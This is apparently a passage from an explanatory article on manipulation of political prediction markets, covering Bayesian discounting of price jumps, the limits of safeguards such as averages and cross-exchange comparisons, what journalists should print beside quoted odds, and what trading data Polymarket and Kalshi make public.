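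High volume is not a reliable sign of accuracy. Clinton and Huang found that markets with higher volume were no more accurate after controlling for question type. Asterisk found a link between volume and accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days.

### Discounting a sudden jump

Suppose a contract jumps from 50% to 60% and nobody knows why. The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured how common manipulation is. Say that 1% of such jumps are manipulation, and that the trading looks suspicious in a way that is ten times likelier under manipulation than under honest trading. By Bayes' rule, the odds of manipulation are

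(1/99) × 10 = 0.101

which is a probability of about 9%. If a manipulated jump contains no information, the best estimate is 50% in that case and 60% otherwise:

0.09 × 50 + 0.91 × 60 ≈ 59

Even quite suspicious trading therefore lowers the estimate by only about a point, provided manipulation is rare to begin with.

A 1% starting probability of manipulation is hard to defend when the contract is on a local race, a few thousand dollars would move the price, and a candidate's donors want good news before a fundraising deadline. In the table, the trading pattern stays the same and only the starting probability changes.

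| Chance of manipulation before looking at the trades | Chance afterwards | Best estimate of the event |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 59% |
| 5% | 34% | 57% |
| 20% | 71% | 53% |
| 50% | 91% | 51% |

At 20%, readers should ignore most of the jump. Many contracts have little enough trading for this to matter. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* reports that contests in Texas, Maine, Michigan and one Kentucky district made up 67% of all state-level betting, while most of the thousands of other markets saw little trading.

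The calculation makes the generous assumption that an honest jump is fully justified. Clinton and Huang found that prices in the national presidential markets often reversed soon after moving, as if traders had overreacted to news. In a thin market, an honest jump may reflect one person's hunch. If only half of the jump is justified, the probability in the honest case is 55%, and the estimate in the third row falls from 53% to 51%.

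A likelihood ratio of ten is also high for evidence from trading. About a tenth of ordinary trading periods show heavy buying by Ibrahim and Zaki's test, so heavy buying can be at most about ten times as likely under manipulation. After a ten-point jump the ratio is lower, because jumps without manipulation usually involve heavy buying too. If 80% of them do, the ratio is at most 1.25, which raises a 1% probability of manipulation only to about 1.2%. A jump would be stronger evidence if prices on other exchanges didn't follow and no news could explain it.

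### How the safeguards cope with an attack

An outlet can quote an average instead of the latest price. The table shows how many points a ten-point distortion has added to three such figures by the time the distortion ends, if the price is otherwise steady.

| Length of the distortion | 24-hour average | 24-hour median | Seven-day average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 6 hours | 2.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
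| 1 day | 10 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 1 week | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A daily average would have almost erased the 2004 attack on President Bush's contract, which lasted minutes. It does little against a push that lasts for weeks, and on Manifold about three quarters of the distortion remained after seven days. Averaging also dampens moves caused by real news as much as it dampens false ones. If a poll lifts the price by ten points, the 24-hour average has risen by only 2.5 points six hours later. Printing both the latest price and the average avoids having to choose between them, and a wide gap shows that the price has moved recently.

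Comparing exchanges works best when a buyer pushes the price on only one of them, as in 2012, but exchanges often disagree even when nobody is doing this. Over the last month of the 2024 campaign, Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 2.4 points above Kalshi's. Contracts on Harris and on Trump should together have cost $1, since one of them was almost certain to pay, but Clinton and Huang found that they didn't on 62 of the 65 days before the election. Opportunities for riskless profit were greatest in the final two weeks, when the most people were watching. A rule that flagged every gap of a point or two would have raised constant warnings. It would also have missed a distortion that traders on the second exchange had copied, or one whose buyer could afford to trade on both.

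Polls are a more independent check because nobody can move them by buying contracts, but a gap between polls and markets doesn't prove manipulation. Throughout the autumn of 2024, the markets put Trump's chances 5 to 10 points above the leading poll-based models, and the markets ended up with the better scores. Anyone who took that gap as proof of manipulation would have wrongly discounted the markets for months. Polls are also least useful just before an election, when the markets seem to have their biggest advantage. A manipulator can also commission a misleading poll or invent one.

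Order-book depth is a better measure than volume of how much money it would take to move the price now, and wash trades between linked accounts leave it largely unchanged. Low depth can be a false alarm when market makers have withdrawn their offers before a debate or a court ruling to avoid trading with people who hear the news first. High depth can also mislead, because anyone can post large offers and cancel them later. The bettor who backed Romney made Intrade's order book look very deep at the prices he wanted to defend. Checking depth several times a day, on both sides of the price, makes such a display more expensive to maintain.

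Subtracting suspected wash trades from a contract's volume corrects a false impression of popularity, as with the Romanian contract on Nicolae Ciucă. The filters used to identify these trades remove some honest ones and miss some fake ones. More importantly, the corrected volume doesn't show whether the price is right, because a single genuine purchase can distort the odds.

A flag for one-sided trading can catch a sudden burst of buying. Ibrahim and Zaki's version picked out about 60 price moves a day across Polymarket. It can't distinguish manipulation from honest trading, so an editor who treated every flagged move as an attack would soon stop checking them. Someone who buys slowly may never trigger the flag, partly because it compares trading with the market's recent activity, which already includes the earlier purchases. It would also miss someone who holds a price still while the news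 changes.

When a contract has no counterpart on another exchange and no polls to compare it with, a slow, well-funded attempt to move its price could get past all of these checks. It makes sense to give such a price less weight from the start, especially if moving it would be cheap.

### What to print beside the price

Ibrahim and Zaki want journalists to treat odds like a quotation from a source. They suggest printing the exchange, the contract's wording, the time, recent volume and whether the move came with extreme one-sided trading. They compare these details to a poll's sample size and dates. Market depth belongs on the list too. Vincent points out that a price from a thin market looks as precise as any other, whereas a small poll comes with a wider margin of error.

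Here is how that might read for the invented order book from the first section, where $3,310 of buying raised the displayed odds from 51% to 57%:

> Traders on Polymarket put her chance of winning at 57% at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The average over the previous 24 hours was 53%. The price rose six points overnight after unusually one-sided buying, and about $3,300 could have caused that rise. Traders exchanged $40,000 in the past week, a total that includes any wash trades. The contract pays if state officials certify her as the winner by 31 December.

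Readers need the contract's wording to know what it pays on, and the time of the price to judge whether it may be out of date. A television ticker has no room for all this, but it could show the exchange, the time and the cost of moving the price five points. If that cost is only a few thousand dollars, an editor might reasonably decide to leave the price out.

An AI answer has more room for these details, and software can look up most of them. The AI system should also tell the user if its own forecast took the price into account. Otherwise someone who sees a market at 60% and an AI forecast of 59% may think two independent sources agree.

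It isn't known whether such details would change what readers believe, but they give readers more to judge by than the vague suspicion in Choo and colleagues' experiment did. Good Authority doubts that outlets will take enough account of liquidity when every price move gives them a new "update" on a political race.

### What outsiders can check on each exchange

The political scientist Andy Hall imagines a close presidential race in 2028 in which the Republican's price suddenly surges on prediction markets. CNN covers the surge through its partnership with Kalshi. Democrats call the market rigged, Republicans say the price is justified, and nobody can quickly find out who is right. How much reporters could find out would depend on which exchange they were investigating.

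| What a reporter might want to know | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Time, price and size of each trade | Public | Public |
| Whether the buyer or the seller initiated it | Public on the blockchain | Public |
| Whether buying was unusually one-sided | Can be calculated | Can be calculated |
| Whether the same account kept buying | Public, under a pseudonym | Not public |
| Whether linked accounts traded with each other | Can be estimated | Not public |
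| Who the traders are | Usually unknown | Known to Kalshi, not public |

Even Polymarket's fuller public data need care. Ibrahim and Zaki took their trades directly from the blockchain because earlier research had found that Polymarket's own trade feed often mislabels buys and sells. They also had no full public record of past order books, so they had to use completed trades to estimate the cost of moving a price. A newsroom that wants to know how deep a market was on a past date needs to have saved the order book at the time.

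*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* uses anonymised data from Kalshi that includes customers' ages and home areas, which Polymarket's public records don't show. Traders with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the volume in Kalshi's 2024 election markets. Their purchases in the main presidential contracts paid off 50.8% of the time, close to the 51.8% implied by the prices they paid. This is some evidence that a market dominated by a few heavy traders can still have fair prices, but it comes from a single election, and other researchers can't check it unless Kalshi gives them the data too.

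Exchanges could make outside checks much easier without exposing any customer. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that exchanges publish past prices, total buying and selling pressure, volume, any changes to the settlement rules, and contract identifiers that stay the same over time. News organisations could require this in their contracts with the exchanges. Reporters could then spot unusual trading and estimate what it cost to move a price, but only the exchange or its regulator would be able to identify one buyer behind many Kalshi trades.
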